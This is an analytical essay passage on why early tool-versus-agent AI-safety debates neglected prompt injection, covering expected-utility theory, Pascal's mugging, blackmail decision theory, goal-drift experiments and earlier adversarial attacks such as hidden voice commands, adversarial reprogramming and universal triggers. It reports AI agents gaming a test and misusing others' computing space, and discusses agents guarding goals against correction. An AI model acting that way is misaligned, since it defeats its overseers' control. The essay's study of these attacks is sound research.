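In the other passages, the danger comes from the software's own search for a solution. A programmer gives a system a formal test of success and leaves it to find a way to pass. A powerful enough search might find a plan that begins with acquiring more computing power and eliminating people who could interrupt it. Bostrom concluded that a tool that runs such a search may only seem safe, and that it might be better to build an agent openly, so that its programmers can more easily see its criteria.

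Parts of this resemble the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents looked for illegitimate ways to pass a test and misused other people's computing space, though they did not try to eliminate anybody. The debate therefore prepared people much better for overreach, which has done the worst documented damage so far, than for hijacking.

### Drexler's services

Drexler doubted that advanced AI had to be a single agent with its own goals. He expected people to get the same abilities from a large collection of AI services, each doing a limited job and then stopping. Some of the services could be agents, though not ones that rebuild themselves or pursue open-ended aims. He thought that what AI systems might choose to do was a fairly manageable problem, and that the remaining question was how people would choose to use them.

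Drexler's example of a safe service was translation. A translator turns one text into another and then it is finished. He argued that it could know a great deal about the world without ever acting strategically, because training it to translate well at low cost would direct all its effort to translation and remove abilities that cost money without helping with the job. He made a similar argument about the systems that would develop new AI, writing that their optimized components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination".

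In Riley Goodside's demonstration of prompt injection three years later, GPT-3 produced a taunt instead of a translation. Drexler had said that a translator would avoid the classic problems of goal-seeking agents, and the demonstration does not refute him. GPT-3 was not seeking power, and it was a general model told in a line of English to translate, whereas he meant a system built for translation. But a service that does one limited job and has no goals of its own can still follow instructions from whoever wrote the text it processes.

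Drexler's suggestions for control are more useful against prompt injection than most of the others. He proposed limiting what information reaches each component, since a component cannot pass on what it does not have. If the bureau's mail assistant could not search for price lists, no message could make it send them. Drexler was thinking about how much a component knows rather than who wrote the information it receives, but the limit works in either case.

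He also came closer than anyone else in the debate to naming the hazard. In his overview, he listed "adversarial manipulation" between "unpredictable failures" and "criminal use" among the conventional AI risks that would become more urgent if progress was fast. He most likely meant that opponents would manipulate AI systems, because "adversarial" in machine learning commonly refers to inputs designed to fool a system. The phrase could conceivably mean using AI to manipulate people, but he listed criminal use separately.

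### Where each of them located the danger

| Text | Source of danger | Proposed remedy | Role for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky and Tallinn | For Karnofsky, a greedy or malicious user; for Tallinn, a master program or side effects of the machine's calculations | For Karnofsky, a machine that only reports; for Tallinn, safety-aware developers and limited contact with the world | Rivals who sabotage machines, and attacks on narrow AIs where they are incompetent |
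| Karnofsky | An agent with flawed values or a flawed model of the world | Build tools, and stop people from launching unsafe agents | None as authors of the data |
| *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* | A gap between what people meant and what the mathematics selects | Specialists who can find the gap in advance | A blackmailer, in one sentence |
| Bostrom (2014), in the passages Gwern quotes | The operator, or the software's own search for a solution | Rules for questions, refusal of catastrophic ones, and agents built openly | None |
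| *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* | Agents that take wrong actions, and competition that makes agents hard to avoid | None, since a ban on agents would not last | Hackers of a drone fleet, people who mislead Google Maps, and altered images |
| Drexler | Misuse by people, and services that combine in unexpected ways | Limited tasks, separate components, and control over what information each receives | "Adversarial manipulation", in a list |

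### False predictions and omissions

A writer can fail to foresee something by predicting the opposite or by not mentioning it. Karnofsky predicted wrongly when he told Tallinn that no reasonable person would be tempted to connect the oracle to a master program. He also did not mention who writes the data set D. Events can't contradict an omission, but one way to test it is to add a hostile stranger to the argument and see whether the conclusion still holds.

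Karnofsky's false prediction can be defended on the grounds that he was talking about a machine that could design superweapons, and companies first connected language models to mailboxes when the models were far weaker than that. But he also told Tallinn that pretty much all software to date had only made suggestions until people were very confident it was safe to let it act. Yudkowsky responded in 2012 with a list of software that acts without human approval, from the program that adjusts a car's fuel mix to high-frequency trading. He thought people are usually left out because their advice costs too much or adds too little. Language-model agents have followed the pattern Yudkowsky described. Developers gave them access to mailboxes and browsers even though Willison had said publicly in 2022 that he knew of no fix for prompt injection.

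Tools remain safer than agents, as Karnofsky concluded, because a tool that only displays an answer gives a stranger less power than an agent that can pay invoices. But he also claimed that there was no reason to expect a tool to trick its user, because it has no goals. He did not consider prompt injection, which lets a tool trick its user by following instructions from someone who has a motive. Greshake and colleagues used text on a web page to make Bing Chat give false summaries and persuade a user to reveal his real name.

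At most, Yudkowsky and Gwern overlooked prompt injection, but the omission does little harm to their conclusions. If planning oracles already have hidden dangers, hostile strangers are one more. Gwern predicted that people would turn tools into agents despite the risks, as they have, and he allowed that fear of hacking might slow them down. He missed one drawback, but it has not been serious enough to stop them. The same criticism can't be made of Bostrom, because a few quoted paragraphs about operators and searches cannot show what a whole book leaves out.

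Tallinn and Drexler came closer to describing the problem. Tallinn described the loop and warned of attacks on incompetent AIs, but never connected the two. Drexler named adversarial manipulation, which counts as foresight if a passing mention of the general risk is enough, but he gave it two words and no mechanism. His main forecast suggested less of this risk, because he expected training to produce specialists with few abilities outside their jobs. Companies instead found it easier to assign a general model its job through a written instruction, which is why a stranger can redirect it with another one.

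Karnofsky allowed that he and Tallinn might have "the whole framework wrong". So did Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic, who was also on the call in May 2011. Tallinn had compared work on AI safety to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might not be a bomb, or that it might look "very different from what we think it looks like".

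## Why the theory of a goal-directed agent gave outsiders no way to change its goal

People on both sides of the tool-versus-agent debate mostly took their model of a decision-making machine from economics. In that model, the machine has beliefs about the world and a separate goal. What it reads can change its beliefs but not the goal its designers gave it. Anyone who starts from this model will worry a lot about whether the designers chose the right goal, and much less about who wrote the text the machine reads.

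### Expected utility

In the standard model, an agent scores each action A by its expected utility,

EU(A) = Σ P(s | D, A) × U(s)

and takes the action with the highest score. The sum runs over every outcome s that could follow. P(s | D, A) is the probability the agent assigns to that outcome if it does A, given its data D, and U(s) is how good the outcome is by the agent's own standard. Karnofsky's machine with the fixed data set was a simpler version that predicted a single outcome for each action.

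D appears only inside P, so a message can change what the agent expects but not what it values. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) pointed to an earlier version of this split in David Hume's view that a belief alone never moves anyone to act, because action also needs a desire.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave the best-known argument that real machines would work this way in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), and a short version in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). Suppose an agent would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. It will keep traveling in circles, wasting its energy, and anyone selling tickets can keep taking its money. According to a theorem from economics, an agent avoids all such traps only if it behaves as though it were maximizing expected utility. Omohundro thought a machine able to improve itself would look for its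 own weaknesses before any rival found them, and would repair them until it came close to behaving that way.

Outsiders do appear in this argument, then, and hostile ones. But their effect is to make the agent more rational.

*AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's paper, identifies a key assumption, that AIs will want to rewrite their goals as a utility function. The theorem shows that other agents can exploit a machine that doesn't fit the model, but not that the machine will therefore rebuild itself to fit.

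### Why such an agent would guard its goal

A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would judge a switch to making thumbtacks by how many paperclips would result, so it would reject the switch. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) uses this example to explain why theorists expected goals to be stable. Bostrom calls this tendency "goal-content integrity". An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them.

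Omohundro's example was a chess robot that resists a programmer's attempt to make it play checkers too, because it would then play less chess. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he called the utility function the most precious part of a system and wrote that systems would want to "detect deception and to defend against manipulation by others". On this theory, the smarter a machine gets, the more it should resist a stranger's orders.

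In one line of the 2008 talk, Omohundro came close to describing prompt injection. He said that a book-loving agent might acquire the goal of burning books through "some suggestion from a malicious arsonist agent". But he gave the example to explain why an agent would write its goals out clearly and protect them. He saw the weakness as a flaw in early designs that the agent itself would have every reason to fix.

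That makes his prediction harder to refute than it looks. He allowed that the first systems might have goals buried in a complicated algorithm, and his argument was about what they would do once they could redesign themselves. Today's agents may still be at the earlier stage, where an outsider's suggestion can redirect them, but companies have already connected them to mailboxes, and the theory offered little help with this stage.

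The theorists also listed exceptions. Bostrom thought an agent might change its final goals to make its promises believable, to satisfy or frustrate others who care what its goals are, to save storage, or because it has a goal about its own goals. Omohundro imagined a system so poor that it accepts payment for adopting a marketer's products as a goal. Miller and colleagues added that someone who credibly threatened to destroy many paperclips could force the machine to alter its utility function. They state that a rational AGI should change its utility function only if it expects to do better by its current one, so an outsider can change the goal only by giving the agent reason to expect that.

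Bostrom added that the argument covers only final goals, and that an intelligent agent will routinely revise its subgoals as it learns. The stranger who wrote to the translation bureau only needed to change a subgoal. His message gave the assistant an extra errand without asking it to stop helping the owner.

### A forged letter and a bare command

Suppose the bureau gives its bills to an agent that fits the economist's model. Paying a genuine bill is worth +500 to it, because the supplier goes on supplying. Paying a fake one is worth −1,000, and leaving a bill unpaid is worth 0. If p is the agent's credence (its degree of belief) that the bill is genuine, then

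EU(pay) = 500p − 1,000(1 − p) = 1,500p − 1,000

and the agent pays when p is above 2/3.

Suppose the agent receives a doubtful bill and puts the probability p that it is genuine at 0.3. Paying has an expected value of −550, so the agent doesn't pay. Then a forged letter arrives, apparently from a supplier the bureau knows, and confirms the order. If the letter raises p to 0.8, the expected value of paying rises to +200 and the agent pays. The letter has given the agent a false belief but left its goal of paying genuine bills and avoiding fake ones unchanged.

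The forged letter can raise p from 0.3 to 0.8 only if the agent thinks such a letter is about nine times as likely to accompany a genuine bill as a fake one, because the odds must rise from 3:7 to 4:1. If the agent knows how easily people forge letters, it will give this one less weight.

An outsider can deceive this agent into paying, but he can't get it to pay just by telling it to. Suppose he sends the words "send me money" instead of the letter. Honest suppliers and frauds both want money, so the words aren't evidence either way, p stays at 0.3 and paying is still worth −550. Capital letters won't help him, and neither will an order to ignore all previous instructions, which if anything suggests fraud.

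The distinction is less sharp if U rewards the agent for doing whatever the owner wants. The agent then has beliefs about her wishes, and an outsider can lie to it about them. An expected-utility agent could also fall for the stranger's story about the accountant, but only if it thought a stranger was likely to know her wishes. It would ignore the same order without the claim.

### Pascal's mugging

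Theorists did study cases in which a few words from a stranger control a powerful machine. Yudkowsky described one in *Pascal's Mugging*, a 2007 blog post. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation for enormous numbers, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of that many threes, each the exponent of the one below, and 3^^^^3 is far larger.

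Almost nobody would believe him, but Yudkowsky was considering a machine that sets the probability of a claim by the length of its shortest description, and the threat can be described briefly. The machine gives it a tiny probability, but one not nearly small enough to offset the number of deaths threatened. The expected deaths therefore outweigh everything else in the calculation, and the machine hands over the money.

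*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turned the threat into an offer with manageable numbers. The philosopher Blaise Pascal meets a mugger who has forgotten his gun. Pascal values the contents of his wallet at one happy day, and he puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected gain is 100 happy days, which is more than the one his wallet is worth, so Pascal hands it over.

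In "Pascal's Mugging", the mugger first checks that Pascal maximizes expected utility and sets no upper limit on how much good he can care about. A less consistent man would have walked away. Pascal wants happy days both before and after the conversation. The mugger gets the wallet without changing that goal, by promising so many happy days that handing it over has the higher expected utility. The forged letter works the same way, except that the mugger's claim can be absurd if the promised reward is big enough.

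People argued for years about how to solve Pascal's mugging. *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem* distinguishes Yudkowsky's version from Bostrom's. A policy of ignoring all threats works against Yudkowsky's mugger but not against Bostrom's, who makes an offer instead of a threat, so Bostrom's version remains a puzzle about what to believe. In *Planning for Pascal’s Mugging*, Russell (2022) has a friend advise Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected utility. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post recognized the security problem, writing that if such threats counted, anyone could "yank my chain" with unfounded assertions and big numbers.

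The debaters knew this literature, and Karnofsky's 2012 critique links to Yudkowsky's post, so they could hardly have thought a stranger's words were harmless. But they had studied a stranger who exploits the agent's calculations.

### Blackmail

Technical work also supported the one sentence about blackmail in Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky. The fullest treatment came three years later from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an AI that trades shares and sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can read the AI's source code, and so predict its behaviour perfectly, finds out whether the scandal is real. He sends a message asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or if there is a scandal and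 the AI will refuse. The message explains all this.

An AI that treats its own actions as evidence reasons that if it pays, there must be no scandal and it loses only $100 million, whereas if it refuses, there must be one and it loses $150 million. So it pays, although paying has no effect on whether the scandal exists. An AI that pays loses about $100.2 million on average, because the message arrives whenever there is no scandal. An AI that refuses loses an average of $0.6 million, all from the rare scandal.

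An agent that reasons only about what its actions cause avoids this trap but is vulnerable to another. In this one, the researcher plants a computer virus that will cost the AI and himself at least $150 million each unless the AI pays him $100 million within a day. Once the virus is in place, paying costs the AI less than refusing, and the researcher plants it because he knows the AI reasons this way. Soares and Fallenstein propose that the agent choose a policy, a rule for what to do on seeing each possible message, before it considers the message it has actually received. The best policy is never to pay, and a researcher who predicts that has no reason to plant the virus.

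*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) makes a similar argument about a blackmailer who sometimes predicts wrongly. An agent that always pays loses $1,000, while one that always refuses gets a letter by mistake 0.09% of the time and loses $900 on average. So the agent should refuse even after receiving the letter.

Omohundro hoped that agents would repair their own weaknesses, but Soares and Fallenstein also found a case where one would not. If the blackmailer already has a copy of the AI's original code, an AI that reasons only about causes treats the blackmailer's prediction as beyond its control. It therefore has no reason to modify itself to refuse, and on some assumptions it would pay $49 million to avoid the modification. They concluded that an agent needs a sound way of making decisions as well as the right preferences.

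These theorists also recognised dangers outside the goal. They knew that a message could cost an agent $100 million without changing its preferences. But their defence works by removing the blackmailer's motive, which suits an opponent who studies one rich victim and loses money if his bluff fails. A stranger who sends the same hidden paragraph to 10,000 mailboxes loses nothing when most of them ignore it, and he doesn't need to predict what any recipient will do.

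### An agent whose goal is text

In the 2007 post, Yudkowsky explained why a machine would not dismiss the mugger as a person would: "An AI is not given its code like a human servant given instructions." He meant that the code is the machine, and that nothing separate inside it checks whether the code is sensible. Language-model agents turned out to be more like the servant, because they get their job as a written instruction, in the same context as any stranger's text.

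Experiments on "goal drift" show how much an agent's working goal depends on wording. Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, gave agents a goal in the system prompt and then pressured them to pursue a competing one. One version of the prompt only stated the goal, while another added a reminder that begins "Remember: your one and only goal is to maximize profits". Every agent drifted, though to very different degrees, and the reminder reduced the drift substantially. The reminder would be useless to an expected-utility agent that maximizes profits, because it contains no information about the world.

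*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports a related test. The researchers gave newer models the record of a simulated share-trading run in which an older model, GPT-4o-mini, had drifted from its goal over 30 steps, and had them continue it for ten more. Models trained to reason before answering resisted the drift better, but most varied a lot from run to run, and small changes in the context could undo their resistance. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept consistently to the assigned goal. In the economist's model, an agent that reads a record of another agent's lapses learns about the other agent but gains no reason to change its own goal.

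Neither experiment quite tested prompt injection, since the agents were trading shares in a simulation and the pressure on them was continuous rather than hidden in one document. The rewriting test by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell is closer, because a forged argument mostly stopped working once it no longer sounded like the model's own reasoning, whereas style should barely matter to an agent that treats every message as evidence.

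### Whether a hijacked agent is a misaligned one

A defender of the older writers could reply that they were right to warn that agents would fail to want what their owners want. The hijacked mail assistant sent a stranger the price lists against its owner's wishes, so on this view it was misaligned.

Many people who build and study these systems do talk this way. OpenAI published "Self-replicating prompt injections exist" in September 2026 as one of its misalignment reports, according to the reference list of *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026). The same list includes a report on "self-generated" injections in compaction summaries, the digests an agent writes when its context gets too long. *ReasAlign* (2026) describes a defence that trains the model itself to resist injections and calls the result better "safety alignment". In philosophy, *Normative Conflicts and Shallow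 AI Alignment* (2025) argues that prompt injection jeopardizes attempts to align language models with human values, though it uses the term to mean jailbreaking.

This usage is sensible if alignment means that a model behaves as its principals want. Developers train agents to give strangers' text no authority, and a hijacking shows that the training did not fully work. But Omohundro and Bostrom were describing something narrower, an aim of the agent's own that it pursues across situations and protects. If one stranger's email gets the assistant to forward the price lists on Tuesday, and another's gets it to delete them on Wednesday, no aim of the assistant's own concerning the price lists explains both actions, since it would have done neither without the emails.

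The theory can't be saved by saying that the assistant's real goal is to obey whatever instruction it has just read. A utility function can be found to fit almost any behaviour, but this one also predicts behaviour that none of the known hijackings has shown. An agent that valued obedience to strangers for its own sake would look for strangers to obey, hide the habit from its developers and resist training meant to remove it.

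The distinction also matters in practice. Keeping strangers out of an agent's mailbox won't make it safe if it has a bad aim of its own, but if it is merely open to hijacking, hijacking poses no danger until a stranger can reach it. And if "misaligned" covers every failure to do what the owner wanted, including plain mistakes, then a warning about misalignment includes hijacking but doesn't distinguish it from any other failure.

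### Whether a stronger goal would protect the agent

If the problem is that a language-model agent's goal changes too easily, an agent more like the one in the theory might solve it. The goal-drift experiments give this some support, since agents kept to their task better when the prompt emphasized it. An agent with a fixed goal would also ignore "send me money", as the example of the bills shows.

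A model that followed its instructions faithfully would still be fooled by a good forgery. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) describes a case in which closer obedience made things worse. Models screening email for phishing had a narrow instruction to check whether domains matched. An attacker can pass that test by making the domains match, and the more reliable the rule is, the more exactly the attacker knows what to imitate. The models that followed the instruction faithfully let such messages through, while the ones that caught them had gone beyond it and kept checking what the messages said.

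The disobedient models were arguably more faithful to the real goal, which was to stop phishing, so the result counts against rigid obedience more than against strong goals. But developers mostly give agents their goals as instructions, and an agent that can depart from an instruction to serve the instruction's purpose has more room to overreach.

Strong pursuit of a task has already caused problems. Many of the highly persistent agents that attacked Hugging Face took assignments from agents they did not know, because the assignments seemed to help with the test. Their persistence let strangers influence them by appealing to the task, much as the mugger appealed to Pascal's love of happy days.

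The theory's protection has another drawback, which Omohundro saw. His chess robot resists everyone who tries to change its goal, including its builder. The owner of the translation bureau changes her agent's task several times a day, and she wants one line of text, such as "don't pay that one after all", to be enough. She needs an agent that will drop its task for her but not for the stranger, and making it hold to the task more firmly doesn't help it tell the two apart.

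## Warnings about manipulated machines before 2022, and why the debate did not use them

The economist's model of an agent helps explain what people in the tool-versus-agent debate overlooked. Whether they could have done better depends on what others had already noticed. By the end of 2021, strangers had steered trading programs, a chatbot and a smart speaker in public view, and researchers had shown how an outsider could use input to take control of a machine. These warnings make the omission harder to excuse only if they came early enough to be useful.

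Most of these warnings came too late for Karnofsky, Tallinn and Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2011 and 2012. The main exception is the confused deputy, which Hardy described in 1988. More warnings were available to Gwern, who published in 2016 and kept revising, and to Drexler, who published in 2019.

### A false tweet, a chatbot and a television advertisement

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press and falsely announced that two explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. The Dow Jones index fell by about 140 points within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly once the agency denied the story. Many people blamed programs that read headlines and trade on them without waiting for a human, although nobody knows how much of the selling those programs did. The year before, Yudkowsky had used high-frequency trading as an example of software that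 acts without approval.

The tweet contained no instructions. Like the forged letter to the bureau's bill-paying agent, it changed what the programs predicted but not their purpose. But whoever wrote it moved real money by posting text where machines would read it, without breaking into any of them.

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to the public on Twitter, in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day. Users found that it would repeat whatever they told it to, and they soon had it posting racist messages. Microsoft apologized and said a coordinated attack had exploited a weakness it had overlooked, though it had prepared for other kinds of abuse. The attackers typed their messages straight to the bot, so this was closer to direct than to indirect injection. Users manipulated the remote-work bot in much the same way six years later. Tay could only talk, so the damage was mostly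 to Microsoft's reputation.

The advertisement is closer to hijacking an agent. In April 2017 Burger King broadcast a commercial in which an actor asked, "OK Google, what is the Whopper burger?" The company wanted the question to make viewers' Google Home speakers read out the opening of Wikipedia's article on the burger, and many did. Within hours, Google stopped its speakers from responding to the commercial. By then pranksters had edited the article to list cyanide among the ingredients.

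Two sets of outsiders had manipulated the same device in different ways. Burger King could give it a command in the owner's place because the speaker did not distinguish a voice in the room from a voice on television. The pranksters changed the text it read aloud in response. They could have done real harm if the speaker had also been able to spend money based on that text. It could only read aloud, and most people treated the affair as an annoying stunt.

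### Commands that sound like noise

Burger King didn't hide its command, but researchers had shown how to do so a year earlier. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) looked for sounds that a phone would treat as speech but a person would dismiss as noise, to test whether an attacker could give a phone orders without its owner noticing.

In the first attack, the attacker doesn't know how the phone's speech recognizer works. He takes a spoken command, removes features of the sound that people rely on but recognizers tend to ignore, and adds noise. Then he adjusts the result by trial and error until the phone understands it but a person does not.

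The team played three garbled commands to an Android phone and an iPhone from about three metres away. The phones recognized 60% of the garbled commands and 85% of the normal versions, while paid listeners understood 41% of the garbled commands and 81% of the normal ones. "OK Google" worked best, with the phones recognizing the garbled version 95% of the time and the listeners only 22%. "Call 911" failed because 94% of listeners understood the garbled version.

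An attacker who knew how the recognizer worked internally did far better. The team spent 32 hours computing a single command, an order to take a picture, for use against Sphinx, an open-source recognizer. When they played it from half a metre away, Sphinx recognized it in 82 of 100 attempts. Listeners who tried to transcribe commands of this type got the meaning right once in 377 attempts. In another test, the team put a hidden command between two ordinary spoken phrases, and only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe it.

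Hidden commands were dangerous because they could use the phone's own functions. A command could make a phone post its owner's location or open a web page that installs malware, and a popular video could carry the command to many phones at once. In the slides for their talk, Carlini and colleagues gave texting a premium-rate number as an example of a present-day attack and "Okay google, pay John $100" as a possible future one.

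This is much like the hijacking of an agent, except in how the order arrives. Here the attacker imitates the owner giving an order, whereas the stranger who wrote to the translation bureau planted his order among messages the assistant had to read.

### A network made to do another job

Most attacks on neural networks at the time were meant to produce a wrong answer, such as a car's vision system detecting a stop sign that wasn't there. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, wanted to make a network do an entirely different job without altering the network.

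They used six networks that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They put a small picture containing one to ten squares in the middle of a large image and surrounded it with a frame of coloured noise they had computed in advance. The network still answered with one of its usual labels, but the label now depended on the number of squares. "White shark" stood for three squares and "ostrich" for ten.

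Let f be the network, x the small picture and g(x) the answer the attacker wants, here the number of squares. He needs a way h of putting x in a frame, and a key k for translating the labels, so that

k(f(h(x))) = g(x)

for as many pictures as possible. He computes the frame once, and the network then does the work for every new picture. The six networks counted squares correctly at least 97% of the time. With different frames, they read handwritten digits with an accuracy of about 95% or more, and sorted small photographs into ten unfamiliar categories with an accuracy of 59% to 69%. A network that had been through extra training against ordinary attacks was just as easy to reprogram for reading digits.

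Elsayed and colleagues explained why simpler machines, such as linear models, are immune. A linear model multiplies each part of its input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so the frame only adds a constant. That constant can push every answer in the same direction, but it can't change how the model treats the picture. In a deep network the parts of the input interact, so one part can determine what the network does with another. A language model needs this property to handle its owner's mail as she requests, but the same property allows text in the mail to change how the model handles her request.

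They said the possible consequences included turning AI-driven assistants "into spies or spam bots", and thought similar attacks might work on text. Three months later, *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks* (2018) extended the method to programs that classify text, including a version of the attack built using only the classifier's outputs.

The image demonstrations fell short of hijacking an agent. The attacker knew the network's parameters and supplied the entire image, so no innocent user was involved. The most direct harm Elsayed and colleagues described was theft of computing power, such as making an online photo service solve the puzzles websites use to keep out bots.

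### Phrases that control a model's answer

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, came closer to planted text. They searched for a short string of words that would produce a chosen answer when added to almost any input. In symbols, they wanted the trigger t that minimizes

E[L(y, f(t, x))]

where f is the model, x an ordinary input, y the answer the attacker wants, L a measure of how far the model is from giving that answer, and E the average over many inputs. The search can begin with a string as dull as "the the the". It repeatedly replaces words with others that should bring the model closer to y, judging by a calculation of how its error would change.

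Adding the nonsense words "zoning tapping fiennes" to favourable film reviews cut one model's accuracy on them from 86% to 29%. Similar strings of words, called triggers, also worked on question-answering models when placed in the paragraph where the model looked for its answer. One trigger made a model answer "donald trump" to 48% of questions that began with "who", and it worked between 4% and 22% of the time on three other models it had not been designed for. Another trigger made GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, write racist text even when the user's own words were harmless.

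The question-answering attack closely resembles indirect prompt injection. Search engines and home assistants use such models to answer people's questions, and Wallace and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could edit a web page the model reads to control the answers users get. But the attacker can only cause a wrong or offensive answer. He also has to compute his trigger using a model he can inspect, whereas Riley Goodside needed only a sentence of English three years later.

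The table shows how near each case came to an outsider hijacking an agent with tools.

| Case | Outsider's way in | What the machine could do | Main difference from hijacking an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| False news tweet, 2013 | A news account | Trade shares | False information, with no instruction |
| Tay, 2016 | Messages to the chatbot | Post on Twitter | The attackers were its users |
| Carlini and colleagues | Sound near a phone | Call, text and open web pages | An imitated owner, with no planted document |
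| Burger King, 2017 | Television sound and a Wikipedia article | Read aloud | Almost no power to act |
| Elsayed and colleagues | An image | Label images | No innocent user |
| Wallace and colleagues | Text the model consults | Answer questions | No power to act, and a computed string instead of an instruction |

### What AI-safety writers said about attackers

By 2016 some AI-safety researchers wanted to study problems they could test on existing systems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) proposed five and illustrated them with a cleaning robot, which might knock over a vase to finish sooner or disable its vision so that it saw no mess. The paper covered only accidents, meaning unintended harm that results from poor design.

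Near the end, the paper lists related topics, including what "a malicious adversary" can do to a machine-learning system. A footnote distinguishes this from criminals using AI as a weapon. Amodei and colleagues had therefore identified the right category and encouraged research on it, but they left the work to others.

They also borrowed ideas from computer security, but treated the machine as the attacker. The robot might exploit a programming flaw in its own reward function, and its designers could isolate the reward from it or set trip wires to catch it cheating. These ideas are good preparation for overreach like the attack on Hugging Face, but they help much less when a stranger manipulates the machine by email.

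"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) stated that systems that only give people a recommendation, "such as speech systems", usually have limited potential to cause harm. But the same year, Carlini and colleagues presented hidden voice commands at the USENIX Security Symposium. A speech recognizer only outputs text, but the phones they tested acted on that text as a command, much as the software in an agent acts on a language model's output.

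Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, took up hostile inputs more directly in a 2016 blog post, *Security Amplification*. An AI that behaves well almost all the time may still have rare inputs on which it behaves badly. He thought it more meaningful to ask how hard it is to find such an input than how often one turns up by chance. That question addresses the weakness in Karnofsky's plan to relax human review after a successful trial. Christiano suggested splitting a task among many copies of the system, so that no copy has to take in much of a dangerous input at once. His definition covers a planted email, but it is too general to make a reader think of email in particular, or of what the system might do after reading one.

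*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) is entirely about attackers. The report came out of an Oxford workshop for experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, drones, counterterrorism and other fields. Among those it covers is anyone who "compromises an AI system" to undermine someone else's security. The summary mentions adversarial examples and data poisoning (corrupting the material a model learns from), and it predicts that attackers will make self-driving cars crash.

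Brundage and colleagues considered technologies that existed or were plausible within five years of February 2018. Goodside and Willison published their posts on prompt injection in September 2022, five months before that period ended. Hijacked assistants therefore fell within the report's subject and period, but most of the examples in its summary involve people using AI as a weapon.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) described nearly all the elements of prompt injection a year before it was named. Its discussion of adversaries is mainly about people who disguise malware or copyrighted images to get past a detector. It also discusses backdoors, which an attacker plants while a model is being trained, for example by posting poisoned text online, and which can later make an agent pursue "a coherent and destructive sequence of actions". Elsewhere it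 mentions a digital assistant that can use a credit card, but that assistant simply makes a mistake and books a flight to the wrong destination.

An example with both the attacker and the assistant would have closely resembled prompt injection. Hendrycks and colleagues came close when they called for defences against poisoned data that adaptive systems encounter after release. They also warned that criminals could take control of autonomous systems through flaws in the conventional software around a model, but prompt injection needs no such flaw. Their example of a failure in finance was the Flash Crash of 2010, in which trading programs overreacted to unusual market conditions, rather than the false tweet of 2013.

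### Five explanations for the gap

None of the debaters seems to have explained publicly why outsiders got so little attention, so the evidence has to come from what they wrote and whom they worked with.

Most writers in the debate were thinking about machines far more intelligent than people, and it is easy to assume that such a machine would not fall for a stranger's trick. Omohundro, for example, predicted that advanced agents would find and repair their own weaknesses. This focus probably contributed to the neglect of manipulation, but it does not fully explain it. Karnofsky and Gwern also argued from ordinary software such as Google Maps, which strangers can mislead. Amodei and colleagues set superintelligence aside because they thought extreme scenarios led to needless speculation, yet they still left attackers out of their five problems.

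A stronger explanation is that hardly anyone expected a machine to receive its goal as ordinary prose, mixed in with everything else it reads. Karnofsky's imaginary program kept its goal separate from its other input. In Amodei and colleagues' examples, designers specify an objective function or train the machine with rewards. Outsiders could then influence the machine only through lies, threats and bribes, which the theorists did study.

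People had been giving phones spoken orders since 2011, but those orders mostly triggered fixed functions, so they were more like pressing a button than setting a goal. The explanation works much less well after 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, which took its task from the text it was given. Hendrycks and colleagues discussed GPT-3. They also knew that users of an image generator had improved its pictures by adding "generated by Unreal Engine" (Unreal Engine is video-game software) to their requests. They still wrote about alignment mainly in terms of objective functions.

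The weakest of the five possible explanations is that the debaters were too worried about machines manipulating people to consider the reverse. Such worry was common. Yudkowsky's oracle might choose its words for their effect on the listener, Amodei and colleagues feared an agent that coerces the human who provides its reward, and Hendrycks and colleagues feared models that deceive their monitors. But nothing shows that one worry crowded out the other. Brundage and colleagues covered both machine-made propaganda and attacks on machines, and the debaters' own circle had spent years on Pascal's mugger and the blackmailer, who are people manipulating machines.

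A lack of contact between computer-security and AI-safety researchers may also help explain why the debate did not use these warnings. The texts divide the subject in the same way. Brundage and colleagues wrote that AI safety dealt with unintended harm, while their own work dealt with intentional harm. They also urged AI researchers to learn from the cybersecurity community, which suggests that too few did. A hijacked agent fits this division badly because the attacker intends the harm but the owner does not.

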